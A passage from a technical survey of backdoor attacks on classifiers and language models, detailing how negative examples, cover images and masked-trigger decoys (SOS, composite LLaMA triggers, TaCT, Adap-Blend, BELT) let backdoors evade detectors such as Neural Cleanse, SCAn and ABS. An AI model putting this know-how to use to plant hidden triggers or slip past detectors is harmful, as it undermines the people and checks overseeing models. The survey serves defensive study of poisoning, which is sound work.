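The false trigger rate counts every non-target text that the model assigns to the target class, including texts it would have misclassified anyway. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) raises this objection to the attack success rate. In one attack it examines, the trigger is a style of writing, such as poetry. On film reviews, models without a backdoor gave the attacker's label to between 79% and 85% of the restyled texts. Rewriting had made some texts unlike the training data and had changed the meaning of others. With a rare-word trigger, the figure was only 8.92%. The paper recommends reporting the difference in success rate between the backdoored model and one without a backdoor.

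The same subtraction makes SOS's false trigger rates look better on IMDB. On the three IMDB fragments with figures for an honest model, SOS averaged 8.12% and the honest model 6.46%, so the backdoor accounts for less than two points. The sentence trigger averaged 75.55% on the same fragments, 69 points above the honest model. Yang and colleagues give no honest-model baseline for the other four datasets. SOS's highest rate, 10.27% on Jigsaw, could be mostly ordinary error, since even the honest model scores only 80.79% there.

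An average over hand-picked fragments can also hide the worst one. The sentence trigger's 55.23% on Amazon averages fragments that almost always activate the backdoor with one that almost never does, and users are much more likely to discover the fragments that activate it.

The false trigger rate also doesn't count cases where a user writes the full trigger by accident. Yang and colleagues tried four differently worded sentences that contained "friends", "cinema" and "weekend", and SOS fired on 95.66% to 95.80% of reviews with any of them. They present this as flexibility for the attacker, but anyone who reviews a film after a weekend trip to the cinema with friends might write such a sentence. A better measure of exposure would be how often the backdoor fires on unaltered text from real users. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) comes closer to this with 5,000 ordinary queries, on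 which backdoored language models misfired about 1% of the time with one-word triggers and at most 0.3% with longer ones.

### Which negative examples are enough

SOS inserts its words anywhere in a text, so only their presence matters. A trigger that also depends on the position of its words has more possible near-copies. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) studies prompts with two parts, an instruction that states the task and an input that supplies the text to work on, and places one trigger word in each. In the paper's main ablation, LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, had to name the emotion in a short message. The backdoor should make it answer "joy" when "instantly" is in the instruction and "frankly" is in the input.

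Each of the two trigger words can be in the instruction, in the input or absent, which gives nine arrangements. One is the trigger and one is an ordinary prompt, leaving seven near-triggers. Huang and colleagues first trained the model with no negative examples. They then used the two partial triggers that have one word in its proper place as negative examples, and finally added the three near-triggers that have both words in the wrong arrangement. The table gives the false trigger rate for every near-trigger at a poison rate of 10%. A dagger marks the arrangements used as negative examples in training.

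| Position of the trigger words | Honest model | No negatives | Partial triggers | Partial triggers and wrong positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" in the instruction | 2.29% | 1.86% | 2.37%† | 1.42%† |
| "frankly" in the input | 2.41% | 99.96% | 2.61%† | 1.66%† |
| Both in the instruction | 2.97% | 95.22% | 44.25% | 1.42%† |
| Both in the input | 2.81% | 100.00% | 22.62% | 1.74%† |
| Both present, but swapped | 2.49% | 93.95% | 3.01% | 1.23%† |
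| "frankly" in the instruction | 2.33% | 93.83% | 3.04% | 1.42% |
| "instantly" in the input | 2.17% | 2.06% | 2.33% | 1.15% |

The attack success rate was above 99.9% in all three backdoored models, so it gives no hint of these differences.

Without negative examples, the network learned "frankly" alone as its trigger. Every arrangement containing "frankly" fired more than 93% of the time, wherever it appeared, while the two containing only "instantly" fired no more often than in a clean model. The toy gate would have given both words equal weight.

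Training on partial triggers removed the single-word misfires, including the one with "frankly" in the wrong part of the prompt, an arrangement the training set did not contain. The model then needed both words to fire, but it still often fired when both were in the same part. Only the full set of negative examples brought all seven rates down to those of an honest model. Each set therefore reliably suppressed misfires on the arrangements it contained, but on only some of the others.

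Huang and colleagues conclude that the model is not very sensitive to the position of the trigger words. But the swapped arrangement rarely fired, even though the second training set did not include it. Perhaps the network had learned to fire when "instantly" came somewhere before "frankly". Swapping the words always breaks that order, while placing both at random in one part would keep it about half of the time. Huang and colleagues do not report the rates by word order, so this is a guess.

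The full set also has more negative examples, five for every poisoned one instead of two, which could have helped but doesn't seem to be the main cause. With partial triggers only, raising the poison rate from 3% to 10% more than tripled the number of negative examples, and the rate for both words in the instruction fell from 54.21% to 44.25%, with a dip to 24.48% in between.

The number of negative examples matters more for arrangements that the training set does contain. On GPT-J-6B, at a poison rate of 3%, the instruction word alone activated the backdoor 3.44% of the time when each kind of negative example was as common as the poisoned examples, and 35.11% of the time when there were half as many negative examples. Negative examples were also less reliable on models that take both images and text. There, the trigger was a red patch on the image together with the word "perhaps" in the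 question, and the word alone sometimes activated the backdoor more than 60% of the time, even though the training set included it as a negative example.

Stricter triggers needed more poisoned data. At a poison rate of 1% on LLaMA-7B, the attack succeeded 99.87% of the time without negative examples, 39.60% with only partial triggers as negative examples and 28.10% with the full set. At 3%, all three were close to 100%. Huang and colleagues also report that larger models need more poisoned examples, but their results for the 30-billion-parameter version are erratic, with attack success of 96.53% at a poison rate of 3%, 50.27% at 5% and 100% at 10%.

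The number of near-triggers grows quickly with the number of parts. If each of $n$ words can appear in any of $n$ parts or be absent, there are $(n+1)^n - 2$ wrong arrangements, which is 7 for two parts and 62 for three. Huang and colleagues lowered the misfire rates for all seven two-part arrangements by training on five of them, but they acknowledge that preventing every misfire becomes difficult when a prompt has many parts.

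### Defences that change random words

A trigger that needs every word is easy to break by accident. Sagar, Bhatt and Bidaralli tested this in a short preprint, *Defending Against Stealthy Backdoor Attacks* (2022), on an SOS model trained on Jigsaw comments. They assumed the defender does not know the trigger and altered about 30% of the words in each comment before classifying it, skipping very common words such as "the".

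| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.44% | 99.18% |
| ONION (deletes words that raise perplexity) | 68.91% | 67.76% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 80.23% | 26.95% |
| Delete one character per chosen word | 80.35% | 34.05% |
| Replace words with a language model's guesses | 81.19% | 34.76% |
| Translate into German and back | 79.88% | 43.43% |

ONION does badly because SOS's trigger words are common. It also lowered clean accuracy by 13.5 points, probably because it deleted many harmless words. Replacing words at random works much better. If each of three trigger words has a 70% chance of not being replaced, all three survive with probability $0.7^3 \approx 34\%$, close to what two of the defences achieved. The match is partly coincidence, since the model also assigns some comments to the target class for reasons unrelated to the backdoor.

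A single-word trigger would escape 70% of the time under the same treatment. A sentence trigger would probably escape even more often on Jigsaw, where its hand-picked fragments set off the backdoor 99% of the time, but Sagar and colleagues did not test one.

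## Real triggers kept at their true labels: source-specific and adaptive poisoning

Each SOS negative example lacks one word of the trigger. Two attacks on image classifiers instead use negative examples that carry the same trigger as the poisoned examples, so the negatives can't teach a network to tell the trigger from an imitation. They mainly hide the poisoned data from a defender who screens the training set for suspicious images.

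### Latent separability

Just before its last layer, a classifier turns each input into a list of numbers called the input's representation. After a network trains on ordinary poisoned data, the representations of images labelled with the target class usually form two clusters, one for real members of the class and one for stamped images from other classes. Every other class forms a single cluster. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) call this expected separation the latent separability assumption.

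Several defences rely on poisoned images clustering apart from clean ones. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, looks for a second cluster in each class, deletes the images in it and retrains. Activation Clustering splits each class in two and deletes a part if it is less than 35% of the class. Spectral signatures (which Nguyen and Tran tried on WaNet) and the later method SPECTRE rank the images by how much they stand out and delete the highest-ranked ones.

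Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the clusters. The trigger has to override everything else in the picture, so the network may learn a very strong signal for it, which only poisoned images carry. The network may also learn the backdoor as a separate task, so it would not need to represent poisoned images like real members of the class. Clusters are common but don't always appear. Qi and colleagues saw them in six earlier attacks. They also saw them in WaNet when they ran it as a data-only attack at a poison rate of 2%, although Nguyen and Tran had reported a complete overlap. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) found no clusters for one attack on a speech language model.

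The silhouette score measures how well the two groups are separated. For each image, let $a$ be its average distance to images in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. The image scores $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, and the silhouette score is the average over all images. An image with $a = 4$ and $b = 8$ scores 0.5, and one with $a = 4$ and $b = 5$ scores 0.2.

### A trigger that works on one class

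In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) first measured how little an ordinary backdoor depends on the picture under the trigger. They stamped the trigger on 200 images (0.5% of the GTSRB training set) from one class of traffic sign and gave them the target label. The trigger then sent 54.6% of images from all 43 classes to the target class. This rose to 67.1% with 2,000 stamped images from that one class, and to 95.8% with 2,000 from ten classes. The trigger also worked at least 98.7% of the time on random pictures that belonged to no class.

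Tang and colleagues' attack, TaCT, makes the trigger work only on a chosen source class. The attacker stamps the trigger on images from the source class and gives them the target label, then stamps it on images from other classes, called cover images, and keeps their true labels. In the paper's example, a face recogniser mistakes a crooked system administrator for the chief executive when he wears the trigger, but still recognises everyone else who wears it.

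The network can learn this rule more easily than the matching rule in the input-aware attack. Let $u$ be 1 for an image from the source class and 0 otherwise, and let $v$ be 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The backdoor should fire only when both are 1, so a gate that fires when $u + v > 1.5$ is enough. The matching rule is harder because no such sum can check whether a trigger belongs to its image.

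The attack needs few cover images. When stamped source images made up 2% of the training set, adding cover images at 0.1%, or about 39 pictures, cut the rate at which the trigger misled the network outside the source class to 12.1%. Without cover images, a similar number of stamped images from one class had produced a rate of about 60% over all classes. The rate outside the source class levelled off at 4.7% once cover images reached 0.7%. Attack success on the source class stayed between 96.3% and 98.0%, and accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the 96.4% reached by a model trained on clean data.

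Tang and colleagues then plotted the representations of the target class along the two directions in which they varied most. Stamped images formed their own group under an ordinary attack but mixed with the clean images under TaCT. Because the TaCT backdoor activates only for images of certain classes, the network has to keep information about an image's class, and the trigger alone no longer determines the representation.

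They tested four existing defences and a new one, SCAn, on more than a thousand backdoored models. The table gives each detector's false positive rate when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the attacks.

| Detector | GTSRB, ordinary backdoor | GTSRB, TaCT | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.36% | 92.5% |
| Activation Clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
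| STRIP | 1.82% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

Neural Cleanse fails because it looks for one small pattern that works on inputs from every class. A defender could search each pair of source and target classes separately, but 43 classes would require 1,806 searches. Tang and colleagues also helped STRIP by blending each input only with images from the true source class, though a real defender wouldn't know that class. STRIP's false positive rate on traffic signs fell to 54.2%, which is still far too high for practical use.

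### SCAn: borrowing the shape of the other classes

SCAn treats each representation as the sum of two parts, $r = \mu_t + \varepsilon$. The first part is the same for all images of class $t$, and the second describes variation such as lighting or angle. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same covariance matrix $S_\varepsilon$ in every class, and estimates it from a small set of clean images. It then splits each class into two groups with centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and calculates how much better two centres fit than one:

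$$J_t = \sum_{r} \left[(r-\mu_t)^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_t) - (r-\mu_{j(r)})^\top S_\varepsilon^{-1}(r-\mu_{j(r)})\right],$$

where $j(r)$ is the group that contains $r$. Finally, it rescales these values by their median and median absolute deviation, much as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes, and flags any class that scores above $e^2 \approx 7.39$.

This can succeed where ordinary clustering fails. Suppose each image is represented by two numbers. Clean images of a class vary with a standard deviation of 10 in the first number and 1 in the second, and poisoned images differ only by being 4 higher in the second. A clustering method that splits the data into two compact halves will divide the images by the first number, which varies most, and put poisoned images in both halves. Multiplying by $S_\varepsilon^{-1}$ measures each difference relative to the normal spread in its direction.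 The gap in the second number is then four standard deviations wide, so the two groups are easy to separate.

SCAn still worked when the clean images made up 0.3% of the dataset, but it needs enough poisoned examples to form a second group, about 50 when inputs arrive one at a time. Its assumption of shared variation holds only approximately. In a large face dataset, people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

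When Qi and colleagues repeated TaCT on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned and 150 cover images, poisoned images and real members of the target class still formed visibly separate clusters after training with standard random flips and crops. SCAn and SPECTRE each found all the poisoned images. TaCT blurs the clusters enough to defeat simpler detection methods, but consistent labels still let the network represent the two groups differently.

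### Random labels and weaker triggers

Qi and colleagues removed that consistency. Their attacker has no control over training, stamps images from all classes, and decides each label at random:

$$\text{label of a stamped image} = \begin{cases} t & \text{with probability } 1-\eta \\ \text{its true label} & \text{with probability } \eta. \end{cases}$$

The stamped images that keep their true labels are the negative examples, which the paper calls regularisation samples. Training on them penalises the network for relying on the trigger alone, because that would give all of them the wrong label. The trigger is weaker in the training data than at test time, so that it can still determine the label when the attacker uses it. Each stamped image also gets a different part of the trigger, so that the poisoned images are less likely to form a single cluster.

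The first version, Adap-Blend, mixes a faint picture of Hello Kitty into the whole image. Each triggered training image carries a random 8 of the picture's 16 tiles at 15% opacity, and triggered test images carry all 16 at 20%. With $\eta = 0.5$, the attacker adds 150 poisoned images and 150 negative ones, and each set is about 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 training set. The second version, Adap-Patch, uses four small patches. Each triggered training image carries one of them at 20% to 50% opacity, and each triggered test image carries two at full opacity. With $\eta = 2/3$, the attacker adds 150 poisoned images and 300 negative ones.

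The table compares these attacks with three earlier ones, all using 150 poisoned images. The four detector columns give the share of poisoned images that each detector found. A model trained without poisoned images had a clean accuracy of 92.0%.

| Attack | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Spectral signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
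| BadNets patch | 99.9% | 91.5% | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% | 0.47 |
| Blended picture | 89.0% | 91.7% | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 0.26 |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 91.8% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 |
| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 91.6% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% | 0.11 |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 91.5% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.09 |

After the defender deleted the flagged images and retrained, Adap-Blend still succeeded at least 62% of the time and Adap-Patch at least 93%. Activation Clustering and SCAn had already missed the ordinary blended attack, so the evidence that Adap-Blend is harder to detect comes from the other two detectors. The comparison is cleaner for Adap-Patch. When Qi and colleagues used the same four patches without negative examples, SCAn found 92.0% of the poisoned images and SPECTRE 94.7%. With negative examples, neither found any.

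The advantage depended on the setting. With a different network, VGG-16, spectral signatures found 59.3% of Adap-Blend's poisoned images. On GTSRB, SPECTRE also missed every poisoned image from TaCT and the ordinary blended attack, so its failure there is not evidence that the adaptive attacks are stealthier. The attack also became much less stealthy at 1,000 poisoned images, even though the number of negative examples had grown in proportion, because the network still learned a strong signal for the trigger.

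### The cost of conflicting labels

Under TaCT, a network can predict a stamped image's label from the image's true class, but it can't do so under the adaptive attacks because the attacker chose the label at random. The network can memorise each training image's label, but this gives it no rule for new images.

By the arithmetic from the input-aware attack, a network that can't tell 150 poisoned images from 150 negative ones does best by giving the target label a probability of one half. When Qi and colleagues used the same full trigger in training and at test time, the attack succeeded 52.1% of the time. The two figures are this close partly by luck, since a success rate is not a predicted probability. In the input-aware attack, this kind of label conflict stopped training altogether, but here it affects only about 0.6% of the data, and clean accuracy falls by less than half a percentage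 point.

Weakening the training trigger avoids the conflict. Suppose the network's log-odds for the target class, compared with the true class, are $-5 + ws$, where $s$ is the strength of the trigger and $s = 1$ in the training data. With three negative examples for every poisoned one, the probability that best fits the data at $s = 1$ is one quarter. This gives log-odds of $-1.1$ and $w = 3.9$, so the backdoor never fires on a training-strength trigger. At test time, Adap-Blend uses twice as many trigger tiles with a third more opacity, so $s \approx 2.7$. The log-odds rise to about 5.4, and the probability to more than 99%.

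Real networks fall well short of this. Qi and colleagues kept 150 poisoned images and varied the number of negative ones in Adap-Blend:

| Negative examples | Attack success | Poisoned images SPECTRE found | Attack success after SPECTRE and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0% | 78.2% |
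| 300 | 65.6% | 0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0% | 62.8% |

Each step lowers the attack's success rate. With three negative examples for every poisoned one, the attack still works more than half of the time, so the stronger test trigger makes up for much of the loss. The negative examples hide the attack, since weaker and more varied triggers alone left two thirds of the poisoned images exposed. Adding negative examples to a third attack, which uses scattered pixels as its trigger, similarly reduced its success rate from 87.7% to 73.8%.

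The cost is much greater when poisoned images are scarce. The table gives attack success by the number of poisoned images.

| Attack | 50 images | 100 images | 150 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended picture, no negative examples | 69.7% | 81.4% | 89.0% |
| Adap-Blend | 18.1% | 58.2% | 76.5% |
| Adap-Patch | 75.1% | 83.0% | 97.5% |
| TaCT | 93.9% | 96.9% | 95.1% |

Adap-Blend needs enough poisoned images for the network to learn the trigger and few enough to escape detection. Adap-Patch loses less attack success, probably because two opaque patches are much stronger than one faint patch. TaCT loses almost none, and in the GTSRB experiments a tenfold increase in cover images didn't reduce its success. The loss therefore comes from labels that follow no pattern the network can learn, rather than from negative examples as such.

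Tests in *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mostly fit this account. On CIFAR-10, the attack used a square patch and as many negative examples as poisoned ones, with the negative examples taken from classes other than its source classes. It succeeded 100% of the time, against 99.8% without the negative examples. With negative examples and a tiled picture trigger that was incomplete in training, success fell to 69.7%. On GTSRB it was 100% in both cases, so the drop also depends on the dataset.

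### Blurred clusters, loose gate

In the adaptive attacks, the poisoned and negative images carry triggers from the same distribution, so the network is never trained to ignore a damaged or imitation trigger while responding to the real one. These attacks depend on the loose trigger matching that cross-trigger mode and noise mode try to remove. Adap-Blend, for example, uses 8 of 16 tiles, which gives 12,870 possible partial triggers, any of which can appear with either kind of label. It relies on the network responding to the complete trigger at greater strength, which the network never saw in training.

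Qi and colleagues tried several test triggers on the Adap-Patch model. Two opaque patches succeeded 97.5% of the time. Two faded patches, at 50% and 70% opacity, succeeded 59.7% of the time, and a single opaque patch succeeded 25.6% of the time. The model responds to how much of the trigger is present rather than to one exact form.

Neural Cleanse gives a more direct test, because the negative examples were what defeated it in the input-aware attack, WaNet and BppAttack. They didn't help here. When Qi and colleagues used Neural Cleanse to recover a trigger and then trained the network to ignore that trigger, Adap-Patch's success rate fell from 97.5% to 2.2%, close to the 1.7% for an ordinary patch. STRIP caught 99.9% of Adap-Patch's triggered test images, while also flagging 10% of clean ones. Adap-Blend survived both defences, but so did the ordinary blended attack, so the negative examples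 don't explain its survival.

TaCT restricts which images the trigger works on but does not make the trigger more exact. Its training data includes no source-class images that carry a distorted patch and keep their true label. A dirty or half-hidden patch on a source-class image could still activate the backdoor, though Tang and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

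*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) argues that every defence has to assume something about the data or the attack, because a backdoor is otherwise indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. The adaptive attacks break one such assumption, but a linear classifier that Qi and colleagues trained with knowledge of which images were poisoned could still partly separate them from clean ones. Later defences look for this remaining difference in other ways.

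At every layer of the network, Mo and colleagues' method ranks how close an input is to its nearest neighbour from the class that the network finally predicts. A real cat image is usually near other cats throughout, while a dog image with a trigger that makes the network predict "cat" starts far from them and approaches only in later layers. An earlier version compared every input with clean images from all classes, so adaptive attacks could pass as normal. The new version builds a separate detector for each class, from 200 clean images, and gives more weight to layers that separate the classes well.

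The defence screens inputs to a finished model, so the defender does not need to find the poisoned training images. On CIFAR-10 its precision was 94.0% for Adap-Blend and 94.8% for Adap-Patch, with F1 scores of 93.7% and 92.9%. Because the test used equal numbers of clean and triggered images, these figures imply that it caught about 93% and 91% of the triggered images and wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of the clean ones. SCAn caught none of the triggered images.

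*SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) screens the training set. From each image's representation, it subtracts the closest weighted average of clean representations from the same class. The remainder should be small or irregular for a clean image, while the poisoned images in a class should share a common shift. SCR can therefore work even when the poisoned images don't form a visible cluster in the original representation, as long as they deviate in the same direction after the subtraction. It uses 30 clean images per class.

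Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT and Adap-Blend, SCR found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean ones. For the average to be that high, it must have found at least 94% of the poisoned images in each attack. The test was easier than that of Qi and colleagues in one respect, because it included only attacks with a success rate above 80%, typically at poison rates of 1% or 5%. The original Adap-Blend had a success rate of 76.5% at a poison rate of about 0.3%. An attacker who accepts a weaker backdoor may be harder to catch.

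Differences in set-up may also explain why older detectors sometimes do well. *RPP* (2026) reports that spectral signatures detected 85.9% of Adap-Patch's poisoned images and 83.6% of Adap-Blend's, compared with 10.0% and 13.3% in the original tests. Activation Clustering detected 91.7% and 88.0%, compared with none in the original tests.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* reports strong results against Adap-Blend when the defender has only the finished model. It also tests a variant whose trigger includes features of the target class, which should make the backdoor harder to distinguish from the features the network normally uses to recognize that class. Detection remained highly effective even at a blend ratio of 0.8.

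## Decoys made by masking part of the trigger: BELT

The adaptive attacks hide the poisoned training images but still let altered triggers activate the backdoor. Qiu and colleagues explicitly aimed to prevent this. They call a backdoor exclusive if altering its trigger stops it from firing, and their method, Backdoor Exclusivity LifTing (BELT), makes the backdoors in existing attacks more exclusive. The attacker keeps the original trigger and adds decoys, which are images that carry the trigger with part of it masked and retain their true labels.

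### How the score works

A trigger can be represented as a list of numbers $t$, one for each colour value it sets, and an altered trigger as $t' = t + \delta$. Qiu and colleagues call $t'$ a fuzzy trigger if the model still gives the attacker's output for an image containing it, and an ineffective trigger otherwise. The trigger upper bound is the length (the square root of the sum of squares) of the largest alteration $\delta_{\max}$ that still leaves a fuzzy trigger.

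A bound of 6 means little without knowing how far the trigger could have moved. The score therefore compares it with the perturbation boundary $\delta_b$, which shifts every colour value to whichever end of its permitted range is farther away. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value of 0.8 goes to 0 and a value of 0.3 goes to 1, so no alteration can be longer than $\delta_b$. The exclusivity of a backdoor is

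$$\mathrm{Excl} = 1 - \left(\frac{\|\delta_{\max}\|_2}{\|\delta_b\|_2}\right)^{(t_{\max}-t_{\min})\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of colour values in the trigger and $t_{\min}$ and $t_{\max}$ are the ends of the range. The score is 0 if the backdoor still fires with every value at its far end, and it approaches 1 if the slightest alteration stops it.

Nobody can compute the bound exactly for a deep network, so Qiu and colleagues estimate it by gradient descent, separately for each of 100 triggered images, and average the scores. Their first attempt minimised the model's loss on the target label minus a multiple of $\|\delta\|$. This rewards the alteration for growing but gives it no particular direction, and the search often got stuck. The final version minimises

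$$\ell(F(x_{t'}),\, y_t) + \lambda\, \|\delta_b - \delta\|_2,$$

which pulls the alteration towards the boundary while the first term keeps the backdoor firing. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.1. In the second half of the search it changes at every step by the gap between the target class's probability and that of its strongest rival. While the backdoor fires comfortably, $\lambda$ grows and the pull strengthens. When a rival class takes the lead, $\lambda$ shrinks and the first term regains control. The search should therefore settle where the backdoor is about to fail.

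### The decoys and the loss

For the patch attack, Qiu and colleagues poisoned 1% of the training set and spent half of that on decoys. On CIFAR-10 this makes about 250 images with the whole patch and the label "automobile", and about 250 with a random 20% of the patch masked and their true labels. The patch is a block of 6 by 6 random pixels. With $D$ for the clean images, $D_t$ for the triggered ones and $D_c$ for the decoys, the loss is

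$$\mathcal{L}_{DO} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \ell(F(x), y) + \sum_{x_t \in D_t} \ell(F(x_t), y_t) + \sum_{(x_c,y) \in D_c} \ell(F(x_c), y).$$

Each sum is an ordinary classification loss, so an attacker who controls only the training data can run the attack by supplying the images. The masked patches are the same negative examples that raised the toy gate's threshold from 0.5 to 0.9.

Earlier in 2023, *Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proposed decoys for a data-only attacker, made by adding noise to the trigger and keeping the correct label. Its aim was narrower than BELT's, to defeat defences that search for the trigger by gradient descent. If the backdoor fires on a wide range of variations of the trigger, almost any step size leads the search into that range, but if the range is narrow, a large step jumps over it and a small one makes the search slow and likely to settle somewhere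 else.

A training-control attacker can add a further term, the momentum centre loss. For each class $i$ the attacker keeps a running centre $C_i$ of the network's features at its last convolutional layer, using clean images only:

$$C_i \leftarrow 0.99\, C_i + 0.01\, f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the feature vector of the latest clean image from that class. The extra loss pulls each poisoned image towards a centre:

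$$\mathcal{L}_{MC} = \sum_{x_t \in D_t} \|A(x_t) - C_{y_t}\|^2 + \sum_{(x_c,y) \in D_c} \|A(x_c) - C_y\|^2,$$

with $A(x)$ for the features of $x$. (The original uses the mean squared error, which differs only by a constant factor.) A picture of a frog with the complete patch has to look like an automobile at this layer, and the same frog with seven patch pixels missing has to look like a frog. The term therefore pushes the trigger and its near-copies apart, and it also places triggered images among real members of the target class.

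### Results on four attacks

Qiu and colleagues added BELT to four existing attacks: the patch, a picture of Hello Kitty blended over the whole image at 20% opacity, the input-aware dynamic attack, and ISSBA, in which a steganography network hides a string in each image as faint noise, different for each one. They tested on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. The table gives results for each attack alone, with BELT's decoys (data-only), and with the decoys plus the centre loss (training control).

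| Attack | Version | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 exclusivity | GTSRB exclusivity | TinyImageNet exclusivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Honest model | 94.69% | – | – | – | – |
| Patch | Plain | 93.17% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 34.01% |
| Patch | Decoys | 94.85% | 99.98% | 84.55% | 84.14% | 67.19% |
| Patch | Decoys and centre loss | 94.62% | 100.00% | 87.09% | 89.34% | 72.30% |
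| Blended picture | Plain | 95.28% | 99.79% | 0.99% | 3.92% | 29.27% |
| Blended picture | Decoys | 94.48% | 98.47% | 16.18% | 20.70% | 49.22% |
| Blended picture | Decoys and centre loss | 94.61% | 99.14% | 20.06% | 24.21% | 53.98% |
| ISSBA | Plain | 94.80% | 99.03% | 21.98% | 23.34% | 43.00% |
| ISSBA | Decoys | 95.16% | 97.57% | 23.73% | 25.76% | 46.66% |
| ISSBA | Decoys and centre loss | 94.13% | 99.97% | 27.33% | 29.68% | 53.03% |
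| Input-aware | Plain | 93.32% | 99.93% | 6.18% | 14.84% | 38.19% |
| Input-aware | Decoys | 92.78% | 97.04% | 29.67% | 48.89% | 55.19% |
| Input-aware | Decoys and centre loss | 93.34% | 99.56% | 36.71% | 75.07% | 89.26% |

Attack success stayed above 97% in every test and never fell below 98.78% on the other two datasets. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than two percentage points. The plain patch model was less accurate than the model with no backdoor and the BELT version was more accurate, so much of this change is probably variation between training runs.

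The plain input-aware attack scored only 6.18% on CIFAR-10, which fits the earlier evidence that cross-trigger mode doesn't train the network to reject damaged copies of an image's own trigger. But Qiu and colleagues retrained the attack themselves and don't say whether they kept cross-trigger mode, so the score may partly reflect their version of the attack.

ISSBA scored highest of the plain attacks and gained least. Qiu and colleagues say it started high because its hidden noise changes each colour value by at most about 0.05, which leaves little room for alteration, and because each trigger is specific to one image.

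### Masking, noise and fresh patches

Qiu and colleagues also trained patch models on CIFAR-10 with decoys made by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the patch, or by replacing the patch with a new sample from the same distribution. Exclusivity was 84.55% with masked patches, 80.05% with noisy ones and 58.43% with new samples. They prefer masking because the attacker can control how far a decoy is from the trigger by choosing how much to mask, whereas a suitable noise level is hard to find and random sampling gives no control.

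These are rough estimates of each decoy's distance from the trigger. A patch of 36 pixels has 108 colour values, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves it about $0.1 \times \sqrt{108} \approx 1$. Masking seven pixels, so that the picture shows through, moves it about 1.8 on typical CIFAR-10 images. Two independent random patches lie about 4.2 apart. The distant decoys did worst, as the toy gate would predict, because they leave a wide gap in which the training data don't determine the response. The noisy decoys scored slightly lower than the masked ones despite lying closer to the trigger, but with one model of each kind, a difference of 4.5 points may be due to chance.

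When they varied the masked share, exclusivity rose steadily as the share fell from 100%, at which a decoy is just a clean image.

### Against Neural Cleanse and ABS

Qiu and colleagues tested seven defences, six of them against only the patch attack. They argued that this attack is simple enough to use in practice and that most defences work well against it.

The BELT paper ran Neural Cleanse ten times on each patch model and averaged the anomaly index, which varies from run to run. In one test in *ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), Neural Cleanse returned something close to the real trigger 60% of the time, and otherwise a pattern that looked like an airplane's wing, a real feature of the target class. The index stayed below 2 for every BELT model. On CIFAR-10, the pattern recovered for BELT's target class looked like the one from a model with no backdoor, while Neural Cleanse easily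 recovered the trigger from the plain patch model. Trigger size can't explain why Neural Cleanse failed on BELT, because BELT's patch covers 3.5% of the image and Liu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse caught every trigger of up to 4% on a CIFAR-10 classifier.

ABS, the detector that missed the detoxified models of the deep feature space attack, starts by looking for single neurons that raise the score of one class whatever the input. A benign neuron can do the same if it responds to a strong feature of the class, such as a deer's antlers. ABS therefore searches for a trigger that excites the neuron, and it flags the model only if a recovered trigger works more than 88% of the time. On 177 backdoored and 144 benign models, Liu and colleagues detected over 90% of the backdoors in most settings, using one clean image per class. They assume that the trigger works on images of any class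 and that exciting one neuron is enough to raise the target output.

With ten clean images per class, the triggers ABS recovered from the plain patch models worked almost every time. Those it recovered from the BELT models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB worked only about as often as those from clean models. ABS's first assumption still holds for BELT, since the patch works on images from any class. Qiu and colleagues blame the second stage, where the search can't find a pattern precise enough to activate the backdoor. They don't report whether the first stage still picked out the right neurons. If it did, a defender with a better search could start from them.

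*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which sums up a US research programme on detecting backdoored models, found that trigger inversion performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's rounds. According to the report, the method's main weakness is its assumption that the trigger is small and the same on every input. Trigger inversion still misses BELT patches, even though they fit that assumption.

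### Against MNTD, a classifier of models

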